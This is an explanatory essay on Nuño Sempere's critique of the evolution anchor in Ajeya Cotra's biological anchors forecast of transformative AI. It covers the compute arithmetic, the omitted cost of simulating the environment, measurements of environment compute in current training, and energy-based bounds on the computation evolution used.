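# Sempere's critique of the evolution anchor in Cotra's AI timelines report

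## How the biological anchors report turns evolution into a number

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argued that Cotra's influential forecast of advanced AI had underestimated how much computation evolution used. Cotra had counted the computation done by animals' neurons but left out the environment those neurons responded to, which anyone re-running evolution on a computer would also have to simulate.

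Sempere wrote about forecasting with support from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit. Cotra was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk among other causes, and released her forecast as a draft in 2020. In an interview that Daniel Filan (2021) published as *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that the forecast had a practical use for her employer, because a plausible case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years would lead Open Philanthropy to put more money into AI risk and make more specific bets about who would build the technology and how.

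When Cotra announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the key charts without context. The forecast became influential anyway. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the report as 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Few readers can check a forecast of that length from end to end. Sempere examined a single input, asking whether it was right and how correcting it would change the result.

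### From computation to a date

Cotra forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), which she defines as AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. More precisely, TAI would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of roughly every 25. Because this definition doesn't specify what the software looks like, she models TAI as a single trained model, general enough that many copies working across the economy would bring about this faster growth. As a proxy for when TAI arrives, she uses the year in which somebody could afford the computation to train that model.

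A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and the rate of computation in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Cotra writes the totals in powers of ten, so 1e23 means a one followed by 23 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP and was the most expensive training run of 2019.

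The report first asks how much computation it would take to train TAI with the methods of 2020, and then when that amount will become affordable. Measured trends help with the second part. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarised Cotra's assumptions in 2022:

- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
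- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between hypotheses.

For the evolution hypothesis, Cotra let the requirement halve every two years, to a floor of about 1e36 FLOP by 2100.

The 2020 requirement is much harder to estimate, because nobody had trained such a model and there was no trend line to extend. Earlier forecasters, in a tradition Cotra associates with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, estimated the computing power of the human brain and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when a computer that powerful became cheap. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out the cost of finding a program that makes the computer behave like a brain, which could be far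 higher than the cost of the computer itself. In most of her report, she tries to estimate the cost of that search.

### Six anchors and their weights

The search has happened at least once in nature, so Cotra looked to biology for a first guess at how much computation it takes. She calls each guess an anchor. There are six because it is unclear what should count as the "training" of a human brain. One could count from birth or from the first animal that had neurons.

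Nearly everything depends on Cotra's estimate, taken from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, that a human brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP/s. The argument is that a brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each synapse fires about once a second, and each firing counts as perhaps one to ten operations.

The lifetime anchor multiplies that rate by the roughly one billion seconds a person takes to reach full productivity, which gives 1e24 FLOP. Cotra then raised this by about three orders of magnitude, mainly because machine learning systems need far more data than people do. She also ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that someone would have built TAI by now if so little were enough. This raises the median slightly further.

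Three more anchors start from a neural network that runs at about ten times the brain's rate and extrapolate the cost of training it:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. K·P^α is the number of data points needed, with K and α fitted to theory and experiments (α is about 0.8, so data needs grow a little more slowly than the model does). H is the effective horizon length, or how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. H is about a second for a model guessing the next word, but it might be months for a model learning to run a research project. Cotra considered H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she split the network hypothesis into short,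 medium and long horizons.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but assumes only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8. The evolution anchor instead sets the computation needed to train TAI, regardless of model size, equal to all the computation that nervous systems performed from the first neurons to modern humans. This assumes that human engineers search about as efficiently as natural selection does.

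The weights below come from Part 3 of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The medians are the rounded values in Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain, birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 1e32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 1e33 | 10% |
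| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 1e37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | None of the six would be enough | – | 10% |

Some summaries divide the weight among the neural network anchors differently. Epoch AI lists 15% for short, 30% for medium and 20% for long horizons. The evolution anchor gets 10% in both versions.

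An anchor's weight is the probability that it describes the smallest amount of computation sufficient to train TAI. Cotra set the weights partly from the top down. She put 90% on the claim that the evolution anchor's computation or less would be enough, and 80% on the same claim for the long-horizon network. The evolution anchor's 10% is the difference between those two figures, so no separate argument supports it. She told Filan that assigning weights was the "most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", and that most of the criticism she had received was about them. She had also tried weighting every anchor equally, which moved the median little but changed the chances of TAI within five or ten years a good deal.

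For the last row of the table she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century at all.

Combining the weights with the cost trends gives about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive settings, which give medians of 2090 and 2040 according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A week before Sempere published, Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* that her personal median had moved from 2050 to 2040.

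Sempere acknowledged that an anchor with a weight of 10% is not very important on the report's own terms. He cared about it as an upper bound, an amount of computation very likely to be enough even if less might also do. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) suggests why such a bound appealed. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, called the evolution analysis "very conservative" and pointed out that it alone still implies roughly a 50% chance of TAI by 2100.

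### Worms, seconds and 1e41 FLOP

Cotra derives the evolution figure in about a page, multiplying the time since neurons first appeared by the computation nervous systems perform at a typical moment.

To estimate how long nervous systems have been evolving, Cotra reasons that nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably date from around when animals split off from other complex life. She takes a figure of about 6e8 years from an online database of evolutionary divergence times and converts it to about 1e16 seconds.

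The computation at a typical moment is harder to estimate, since animals range from worms to whales and their numbers have changed enormously. Cotra simplifies the problem by using nematodes, a phylum of tiny worms that includes the much-studied *C. elegans*, to stand for the average animal. She assumes a population of 1e21, the middle of the range of 1e20 to 1e22 that a blog post on wild animal numbers gives for nematodes alive today. She assigns each worm 1e4 FLOP/s. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so this is roughly one operation per synapse per second, in line with the estimate for the human brain.

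All nematodes together: 1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

All humans together: 7e9 people × 1e15 FLOP/s = 7e24 FLOP/s

A human brain does a hundred billion times as much as a worm's nervous system on these numbers, and yet the worms come out slightly ahead, because there are so many of them. That comparison is what justifies treating a worm as the average animal. It uses today's human population, which is vastly larger than it was for most of the past, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. Go back a few million years and the human term all but vanishes. Cotra therefore assumes that the typical moment in evolutionary history looked like 1e21 nematodes, and multiplies:

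1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

Cotra uses the word "ancestors" loosely for these animals. She counts every worm alive at a given time, including the great majority that left no descendants in the human line. This fits her stated hypothesis, which covers all animal brains.

Cotra's inputs are rough. Six hundred million years is about 1.9e16 seconds, so rounding to 1e16 loses a factor of two. The same passage also refers to about a billion years of evolution, and in the interview with Filan she said 1.2 billion, which would make the total nearly four times as large. The range for the worm population allows a factor of ten in either direction. In a later comparison with AlphaStar, she puts the ancestors' computation at 3e24 FLOP/s, about a third of the rate she derived. These differences matter little to someone who only needs the answer to within an order of magnitude or two, and Cotra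 says she had not investigated the estimates very thoroughly. Sempere had not looked at the literature, but he found the assumption about worms plausible on its face.

The figure is best checked against Cotra's own text, because retellings sometimes get it wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the forecast, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is ten thousand times too high.

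### The spread around the figure

The model uses a probability distribution around 1e41 rather than the single number. To build it, Cotra first let the inputs vary: the length of the period, the worm's computation, the size of the population, and how much better or worse human-designed systems might be than brains. She then multiplied the result by a second distribution with a median of one (no change), a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and a skew towards smaller values.

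The median therefore stays near 1e41, with a long tail towards lower amounts of training compute. A value five orders of magnitude lower, 1e36, is less than the median for the long-horizon network, so the two hypotheses overlap a good deal.

The skew reflects Cotra's belief that engineers could beat natural selection fairly easily. Animal populations grow as large as their habitats can support, even if a smaller population would evolve intelligence with less computation. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, since a clever animal can die by bad luck, whereas a designed test could measure the desired behaviour directly. AlphaStar gave her another reason. By her figures, its whole training run corresponds to less than one second of evolutionary history, which would make it about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals, yet it plays StarCraft well.

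Cotra considered moving the centre of the distribution down as well, but left it at 1e41. She did so partly for simplicity, since this was the hypothesis she had "spent the least time thinking about". A large shift would also have put the evolution anchor below the long-horizon network, which seemed odd for a hypothesis that assumes less efficient methods. And she suspected that her count was too low in ways that would take time to correct. It omits whatever came before true neurons. For the earliest animals, with only a handful of neurons each, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She called keeping the centre where it was "an easy fudge" to make up for such omissions.

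## Checking whether something is missing from the estimate

Sempere accepted much of what goes into the evolution anchor, including the arithmetic about worms. He objected to what the arithmetic leaves out:

1. Rerunning evolution on a computer would probably produce something as intelligent as humans.
2. Rerunning it means working out what the neurons do.
3. What a neuron does depends on the stimuli that reach it.
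4. Stimuli come from a world, so the computer has to simulate the world too.
5. The figure of 1e41 FLOP covers only the neurons.

It follows that rerunning evolution would take more than 1e41 FLOP, and that the figure is not a safe upper bound.

Sempere's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. To train it, the computer has to run the network that picks moves and also track the state of the board. Updating a Go board takes almost no computation, so the example shows that simulating the world in which an agent acts takes some computation, but not how much. Sempere said he did not know the amount.

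Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post, explained why a simulation of evolution can't leave out the environment. He said that counting only the neurons that fired probably saves orders of magnitude, but you don't know in advance how to make them fire "without looking at all of the environment". Even a complete recording of everything that real animals sensed would not help for long, because once a simulated worm turned left where the real one had turned right, the recording would no longer match what the worm should sense next.

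The missing part includes more than what we would normally call the environment. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also appeared, pointed out that simple organisms do a great deal of computation with cells that aren't neurons, such as immune cells. Dividing the computation into neurons and environment counts all of that as environment.

Other commenters questioned the assumption that a rerun of evolution would produce general intelligence. It might take many attempts. And humans could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded, so Earth's route may have been unusually short. Both points would further raise the computation required, even if simulating the world took none.

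### Two readings of the anchor

Misha Yagudin, the post's other reviewer, thought it unclear whether the report really means simulating all of evolution. Cotra's wording supports two readings.

Read literally, the anchor is the amount of compute needed to rerun evolution. Cotra compares human methods with "a baseline of simulating natural selection", starting from something as primitive as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. That simulation would also need compute to simulate the environment, so Sempere's objection applies in full.

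The anchor also makes sense as a rough prior about efficiency. Cotra hypothesises that human architectures and optimisation algorithms should be "about as efficient as natural selection". The 1e41 FLOP figure measures how much brain activity it took to get to humans, and Cotra guesses that engineers will need about as much activity in their models. The training run need not resemble evolution. Cotra would count any successful run that uses roughly this much computation, whether it trains one enormous model, gives a smaller model far more data than current trends predict, or lets the model grow during training as brains did. The lifetime anchor similarly counts the computation in a child's brain and leaves out the child's environment.

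Sempere's objection affects the efficiency reading only indirectly. Engineers who never simulate the ancient oceans need computation only for the environment their own model trains in, which might take little. But this reading gives weaker support to an upper bound, because the best reason to believe that 1e41 FLOP is enough is that it was enough once, when the brains had a whole planet to respond to. Sempere himself didn't separate the two readings when he wrote that he would expect success "if you literally reran evolution, or if you use as much computation as evolution".

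Cotra's 90% confidence that the evolution anchor's computation or less would suffice assumes that suitable environments are available. She asks how likely it is that every anchor falls short "even given access to the requisite data and environments". Elsewhere in the report, she addresses the resources needed to run these environments.

### Cotra's reasons for adding no environment term

In that passage, which a commenter quoted in reply to Sempere, Cotra acknowledges that all the anchors assume the model accounts for the overwhelming majority of the training compute. She considers this clearly true of a model that works only on text, code, images, audio and video, because its "environment" is just a stream of data. She adds that some abstract mathematical environments might also take very little compute to run and still be rich enough to support extremely intelligent agents.

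The assumption is less secure if the model has to learn by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) in a simulated world with complex physics or other creatures. Cotra still thought the model would probably use most of the computation. As far as she knew, programs that play video games used about as much computation as the games themselves. Those programs were far from perfect play, so larger models could keep learning from the same games, and the environment's share of the computation would shrink. If the world needed other intelligent creatures, copies of the model could play them. She therefore left the environment out of her training formula.

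Sempere agreed that the passage discusses his concern but doubted that it resolved it, noting that Cotra was "not confident" that cheap environments would be enough and called it "less clear" that the model would dominate in a rich world. He didn't fault the already long report for this, but he objected to using the anchor as an upper bound, because that requires more confidence than Cotra expressed. Another commenter thought her assumption was reasonable for the lifetime and neural network anchors, which are based on training environments much like today's, but much harder to justify for evolution.

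Cotra's other, indirect defence is that she left the centre of her estimate at 1e41 FLOP even though she expected engineers to improve on evolution. She did this partly to offset things she might have undercounted, and partly to allow for machine learning researchers who would argue that the true requirement is substantially higher than the computation in all animal brains, although she disagreed with them.

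Cotra doesn't include the environment among her examples of possible undercounts, though nothing in her reasoning rules out this allowance covering it. She puts no number on either the savings or the omissions, so the allowance might cover an environment that takes a modest amount of computation, but nobody could rely on it to cover one that takes a very large amount. Her model also already includes part of the savings, as the long tail towards smaller amounts of computation. In her favour, the improvements she proposes would also reduce the computation needed for the environment, since a smaller population needs less space and a cleaner test can leave out much of nature.

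One commenter argued that such an offset is likely in general, because the computation needed to simulate the environment makes evolution harder to simulate, but other factors make it much easier. The reply was that the report had not estimated the computation evolution used and then adjusted for human ingenuity, but had estimated something else. That description is fair, and it matters most to readers who want a bound, because two unmeasured errors in opposite directions may not cancel.

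### Simple games or a rich world

The commenters also disagreed about whether training needs a simulated world that takes a lot of compute to run. One suggested that the evolution anchor could describe an AI playing "pretty simple games for an enormously long time". On this view, the anchor is large because the model needs vastly more experience, and each hour of experience might take no more compute to generate than it does under the other anchors. The commenter who had doubted Cotra's assumption conceded that this was plausible and that more evidence was needed to decide between the two views.

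Another commenter saw no real problem, arguing that training data can stand in for a complex environment with almost no extra compute. Where data runs out, the commenter said, models can play against copies of themselves, which adds complexity with little compute because running a model takes much less than training it. A respondent accepted that people can simulate environments with less computation than nature uses, but called this a matter of degree and added that simulating many interacting agents would be harder to split across parallel machines.

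Stored data also can't respond to what an agent does. One commenter observed that data anticipating every choice would amount to a giant lookup table. The commenter also noted that DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate expert players, but the program got better by playing against itself, and the next version skipped the imitation. AlphaGo needed an environment that responded to its moves, and a very simple one was enough to take it past its human examples, although the resulting program only played Go.

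Yagudin expected AI to need less computation than evolution did, and Sempere broadly agreed. The simple-games view may well be correct, but it is a forecast about engineering, and evolution is poor evidence for it because evolution didn't take place in simple games. One commenter made a similar distinction, doubting that AI would need the full complexity of a natural ecosystem but treating the evolution anchor as a generous bound based on something known to have happened at least once. Such a bound should include what was available to evolution, even if some of it later proves unnecessary.

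### What environments cost in current training

Cotra's claim about video games was an impression from 2020. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, and several recent papers measure how resources are split between the model and its environment. They report money, time or hardware rather than FLOP, so the comparison with Cotra's claim is rough.

Coding agents offer the best support for her assumption. These agents learn in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where they can edit files and run commands. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 122 training runs at Amazon that used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. For three of the four groups of runs, it estimates that sandboxes cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, the chips that run and train the model. In a sample of traces, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action. Another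 sample used only about a tenth of its reserved processor capacity.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, reported a similar pattern at DeepSeek. About 160 machines with 30,000 processor cores hold up to 380,000 sandboxes at once, or roughly a dozen per core. This is possible because sandboxes are often idle while the model works. Sandboxes can also use little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), 512 simultaneous sandboxes took up 5% of one machine's memory.

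Running the tests that grade the model's code accounts for a larger share of training when measured in time than in money. At Amazon, it took 8–11% of the time in a training step with one set of tests, and 38% with two. The model still accounts for most of the computation. Software environments need unusually little computation because the computer runs the actual program the agent edits instead of simulating an approximation of it.

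Physical worlds have to be simulated, and the compute this takes depends heavily on how much is happening in them. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which presents software for training simulated robots, reports overall training speeds on one GPU, including both the network and the physics. Training ran at about 720,000 steps per second for balancing a pole on a cart and about 92,000 for teaching a humanoid figure to run. Another humanoid trained at about 120,000 steps per second on flat ground and about 30,000 on rough ground. If the network's work per step was the same in both cases, the rough ground accounts for three quarters of the time in the slower one.

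When the model being trained is small, simulating even a simple environment can take up a large share of the training time. *ReForge* (2026) trained a small network to manage the quality of streaming video. Simulating the stream took 59.5% of the training time with 64 parallel copies of the environment, and 44.5% with 4,096. Much of that time was overhead, because each simulator step took about 4.5 milliseconds however many copies were running.

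Running the environment takes even more computation when the environment is a neural network. Researchers train these "world models" to predict what will happen after an action, so they don't have to write a simulator or use a live system. In *WM-R1* (2026), which trained agents to operate Android phone apps, the world model took about 45% of the time, the agent's own reasoning and actions about 35%, and updating the agent about 20%. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of world models for robots, used one GPU for the agent and one for the learned environment.

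The gap can be wider. *Look Back* (2026) found that 100 training updates took 7–8 minutes with an ordinary simulator and 58.9 minutes with a world model that generates images. A version that also works backwards from what really happened took 75 minutes. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), adding a world model multiplied the GPU time per round of training by about 2.7 in one setting and 3.8 in another. Both multipliers are upper bounds, and part of the increase came from having the agent propose more actions.

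Cotra's assumption therefore holds up well for software, which is a large part of what developers now train agents on. In simulated and learned worlds, the environment often takes about as much compute as the model, and sometimes several times more. That is still close to her "same ballpark", and a factor of a few makes little difference to a forecast made in orders of magnitude.

These measurements can't settle the case of evolution, which is much harder. Researchers choose environments they have the compute to run, so a world that needed a million times as much compute as the agent would not appear in papers like these. Evolution also had to start from almost nothing, whereas language-model agents have already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing when they enter their sandboxes, so they get the benefit of a rich world without simulating one.

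The environment's share of the computation also depends on the size of the agent. The model in Amazon's runs performs billions of operations for each word it writes, so almost any software environment takes little computation by comparison. Cotra's average animal is a worm that performs 10,000 operations per second. Simulating the worm's body and the soil, water and chemistry around it could easily take more computation than that, so we can't assume the environment's share would be as small for evolution as it is in today's coding runs.

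## Estimating the size of the missing cost

Cotra estimates that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment perform about 1e25 FLOP per second. Simulating the environment would therefore double the evolution anchor if it took another 1e25 FLOP for each second that passes inside the simulation.

Yagudin gave Sempere a scale for judging the error, based on how much compute the environment needs relative to the neurons. An extra 10% (1e24 FLOP per simulated second) is within the model's precision. An equal amount (1e25) is concerning, ten times as much (1e26) is a mistake, and 10^10 times as much (1e35) is "a disaster".

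The answer depends mostly on what you multiply by:

| What needs simulating | Multiplication | FLOP per simulated second | Compared with the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft world | 1 × 5e11 | 5e11 | 20 trillion times less |
| The atmosphere, on one weather supercomputer | 1 × 6e16 | 6e16 | 170 million times less |
| Each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth | 5e12 × 1e12 | 5e24 | Half as much |
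| Each human-sized creature | 1e10 × 5e14 | 5e24 | Half as much |
| Each nematode | 1e21 × 1e11 | 1e32 | 10 million times more |
| Each atom | 1e44 × 1 | 1e44 | 1e19 times more |

The first two rows are Sempere's own examples. For the video game Minecraft, he added up the speeds of the recommended processor and graphics card. For a whole planet, he pointed to a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that performs 60 petaFLOPS, or 6e16 FLOP/s.

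The Minecraft and weather estimates are both far too small to matter. To match the computation done by the neurons, you would need a Minecraft machine for every 5-by-5-metre patch of the Earth's surface, or a weather supercomputer for every three square kilometres. The weather figure is also too high, because a simulation has to run faster than the weather to be useful for forecasting. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite an atmospheric model on an older Japanese machine that needs about 4e16 FLOP per simulated day. That is 5e11 FLOP per simulated second, about the same as Minecraft.

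Neither Minecraft nor the supercomputer supports Sempere's claim that the error "could range many, many orders of magnitude". For the error to be that large, the simulated world would have to be much more detailed, or its computation would have to grow with the number of creatures. Sempere knew that the computation for Minecraft was negligible next to that for the neurons. He also noted that the supercomputer simulates only the atmosphere, and he called his range "overly broad".

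### Squares, worms and atoms

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum calculated the next three rows, starting from a budget of 4e24 FLOP per simulated second, which is small enough to leave the total almost unchanged. Spread over the Earth's 5e14 square metres, that budget gives each 10-by-10-metre square roughly 1e12 FLOP/s. The commenter took this to be the speed of a high-end graphics card and probably enough for detailed physics.

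Sempere wasn't sure he accepted the division into squares. Animals, water and air move from one square to the next, so the computer also has to simulate the boundaries, unless the world is a series of closed rooms. The commenter suggested saving computation by concentrating it where the creatures are. Sempere agreed in principle but worried about the extra memory and about keeping the world consistent.

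At Cotra's population of 1e21, each square also holds about 200 million worms, so a graphics card that could draw a detailed scene for one player has 5,000 FLOP/s for each worm. If that is enough to simulate the environment, the environment increases the total by half, which Cotra's unquantified allowance for omissions could plausibly cover.

If every worm had its own graphics card running at 1e11 FLOP/s, the environment would take 1e32 FLOP per simulated second, and the whole of evolution would take 1e48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms matter much and preferred one card for each of 10 billion human-sized creatures. At 5e14 FLOP/s, each card could render nearly photorealistic surroundings.

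Almost all of Cotra's 1e41 FLOP comes from simulating the neurons of worms, and there is little reason to count those neurons if the worms are left out of the simulated environment. Simulating surroundings at 5e14 FLOP/s would add only half to the computation of a human brain, but a worm's nervous system does so little computation that adding 10,000 FLOP/s per worm for surroundings would double the total. At 100,000 FLOP/s per worm, the anchor would be a "mistake" on Yagudin's scale. That is a ten-millionth of the speed of a high-end graphics card, so the objection could matter even if the simulated world is crude.

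The last row comes from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* (2022) argues that neurons deserve no special place in a count of evolution's work. When a person learns, changes in the brain are the progress, so it makes sense to count the brain's operations. Natural selection works on DNA, and a gene spreads or disappears because of everything that affects survival, including the gut, the heart and the weather. The essay therefore counts molecules:

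1e28 atoms per person × 1e10 people × 1e6 for other life and the environment = 1e44 atoms

1e44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s each × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 FLOP

The essay gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 operations, which don't follow from its own factors. Ahuja and Schmidt also get 10^60 operations and think 10^70 is probably a typo.

Even the corrected figure is very rough. Sempere concedes that one operation per atom per second is much too low, because each atom's behaviour depends on the atoms around it. But the figure may also count too many atoms. Ahuja and Schmidt doubted that every atom in every human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence, and they found the factor of a million arbitrary. Sempere assumes without argument that molecular detail is necessary. A simulation that detailed would be a very safe way to reconstruct what happened on Earth, but the computation it required would be weak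 evidence of how much a successful rerun would need.

### Looking for the smallest sufficient world

The amount of computation required varies by more than 30 orders of magnitude across the worlds in the table. Sempere suggested narrowing this range by finding the least detailed world in which natural selection could be expected to produce intelligent life, then calculating how much computation that world takes. He thought this project would suit a research group such as Epoch AI.

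Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the missing computation in 2023, during a two-month mentorship programme connected with Epoch. They spent about 15 hours on the first step and five on the computation needed for simulation, then gave up on both.

The computation needed to simulate the environment was hard to estimate because nature didn't produce the environment through operations that anyone could count. The alternative was to extrapolate from existing simulators, but evolution involves vastly more interactions than they handle, and Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't tell how the computation would grow with their number.

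To find the smallest sufficient world, they had to decide what to leave out:

- **Detail:** A simulation could show only what human senses can perceive, but that would leave out microorganisms, which shaped human evolution without being visible.
- **Area:** A small enclosed region still depends on the climate outside it. A smaller planet has fewer habitats and fewer organisms, so useful mutations appear less often. Changing the habitats more frequently might compensate, but nobody knows how frequently.
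- **Time:** Evolution had long periods in which little relevant to intelligence seems to have happened. Skipping them would save computation, provided you could tell which ones they were.

Researchers who simulate the evolution of much simpler creatures have had similar trouble. MIT's *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems* describes how hard it was for a team evolving simulated eyes to decide which parts of the world to include. That team could at least run its simulation and see whether eyes appeared, but nobody can yet run the corresponding test for human-level intelligence.

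Ahuja and Schmidt also came to doubt that the answer would be useful. A smaller world would have a smaller population, so they would have to recalculate the computation for the neurons as well as for the environment. The result would reflect how much they speculated might be enough, rather than how much evolution actually used. If they simplified the world to save computation, they could no longer rely on the fact that evolution succeeded once, but nobody can estimate how much computation a faithful copy of the Earth would need.

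The same trade-off applies to a suggestion from an earlier online discussion of evolving AI in a virtual world. One participant argued that the physics needn't be accurate, and that the designers could choose laws that are easier to compute and more likely to produce intelligence.

### Estimating evolution's computation from energy

Ahuja and Schmidt turned to a method that doesn't require counting animals. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, had treated the whole Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

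E = k × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4e-23 joules per kelvin. Erdil used the principle to find the most computation the Earth's energy could pay for, then reduced the result to something more realistic:

1. The Earth receives and radiates away about 4e24 joules a year.
2. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3e-23 joules. The energy could therefore pay for about 1e47 erasures a year.
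3. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three orders of magnitude.
4. Real physical systems use far more energy than the minimum, which removes four or five.
5. Most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution, which removes two or three.
6. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, so each erasure takes 100 times as much energy as in step 2. That removes two more.

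The result is about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. The reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the total could be from 1e43 to 1e46. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil called 1e45 "sufficiently big to be safe". He deliberately chose a loose bound because it is easier to justify for a process that nobody understands well.

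Carlsmith used a similar method in his earlier report on the brain, which was part of the research behind Cotra's forecast. The report, published by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), combines an energy budget with Landauer's principle to put an upper limit on the brain's computation.

To get a tighter figure, Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy a person actually uses, dividing the energy in a day's food by the computation a brain performs in a day. They reasoned that the result would still be an upper bound because a human body gets more computation from a joule than the Earth as a whole does. This upper bound was 1.67e40 FLOP, which they rounded to 2e40, with a best guess of 1.79e37. Using the brain's energy consumption alone gave an upper bound of 6e40. Both bounds are slightly below Cotra's 1e41.

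The description of the method doesn't lead to those numbers. A person uses energy at a rate of about 100 watts, so Cotra's 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain gives:

4e24 joules a year × 1e9 years = 4e33 joules

1e15 FLOP/s ÷ 100 watts = 1e13 FLOP per joule

4e33 joules × 1e13 FLOP per joule = 4e46 FLOP

That is more than two million times their upper bound. If the Earth receives 1.73e17 watts of sunlight for 1e16 seconds, and a person uses 97 watts, the same calculation gives almost exactly 1.79e46, which is a billion times their best guess. They therefore seem to have divided by a further billion for the best guess and by about a million for the upper bound, perhaps because so little sunlight ends up powering anything like computation.

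The report doesn't explain either discount. The equation in the accompanying spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides "energy in the system" by the energy needed for one FLOP. A large discount is reasonable, since most sunlight only warms the air and the ground. But without it the bound is far above Cotra's figure and even above Erdil's, so the claim to have narrowed the range depends on a number that readers can't check. Ahuja and Schmidt posted their summary as a draft and warned that they might not have fully checked its facts.

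The brain's computing power is also uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the estimates Carlsmith reviewed run from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s. More recently, *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) suggests a range of 1e15 to 1e19 bits per second, which still spans four orders of magnitude, though in a different unit. Any error in this figure carries over directly into the revised anchor.

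The energy method also can't settle Sempere's objection, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge. It puts an upper bound on how much computation nature could have performed, but simulating a natural process can take more energy than the process itself. For example, a simulator has to compute where water flows around a worm, even though the water isn't computing anything in the usual sense. The Santa Fe Institute notes that, relative to the sunlight it receives, the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than current supercomputers. A computer that imitated it might therefore need far more energy than the Earth received. Ahuja and Schmidt list Erdil's 1e45 under "environment simulation" in their summary table, but they write in the text that it probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Erdil's estimate is better understood as a check on Cotra's count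 of neural computation.

### Brain designs and lucky planets

Jennifer Lin argued in an April 2022 review, which she later shared as *A review of the bio anchors report*, that rerunning evolution requires not only a simulated environment but also a way for brains to sense it and act in it, and a range of possible brain designs to search. She thought the environment might take a significant share of the computation, but she didn't expect it to hold up progress, given the state of virtual reality.

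Lin worried more about the range of designs. Brains have complicated connections that run forwards and backwards, and their structure changes during an animal's life. She argued that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that we don't know how to specify that space. Researchers could define it so narrowly that it contains no working design, or so broadly that the search never finds one, however much computation it has.

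Lin gave no adjustment in FLOP. One commenter attributed the disagreement to different intuitions, with Lin putting roughly 50% on the possibility that the brain has some essential design we couldn't find this way, Cotra about 10%, and the commenter at most 5%. Lin agreed and said this uncertainty might dominate the debate about timelines.

The selection effect, the possibility that Earth's route to intelligence was unusually short, is easier to quantify. Erdil estimated the correction with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligent life requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. With N such steps, the chance of completing them all in time T is proportional to T^N, as long as that chance is small.

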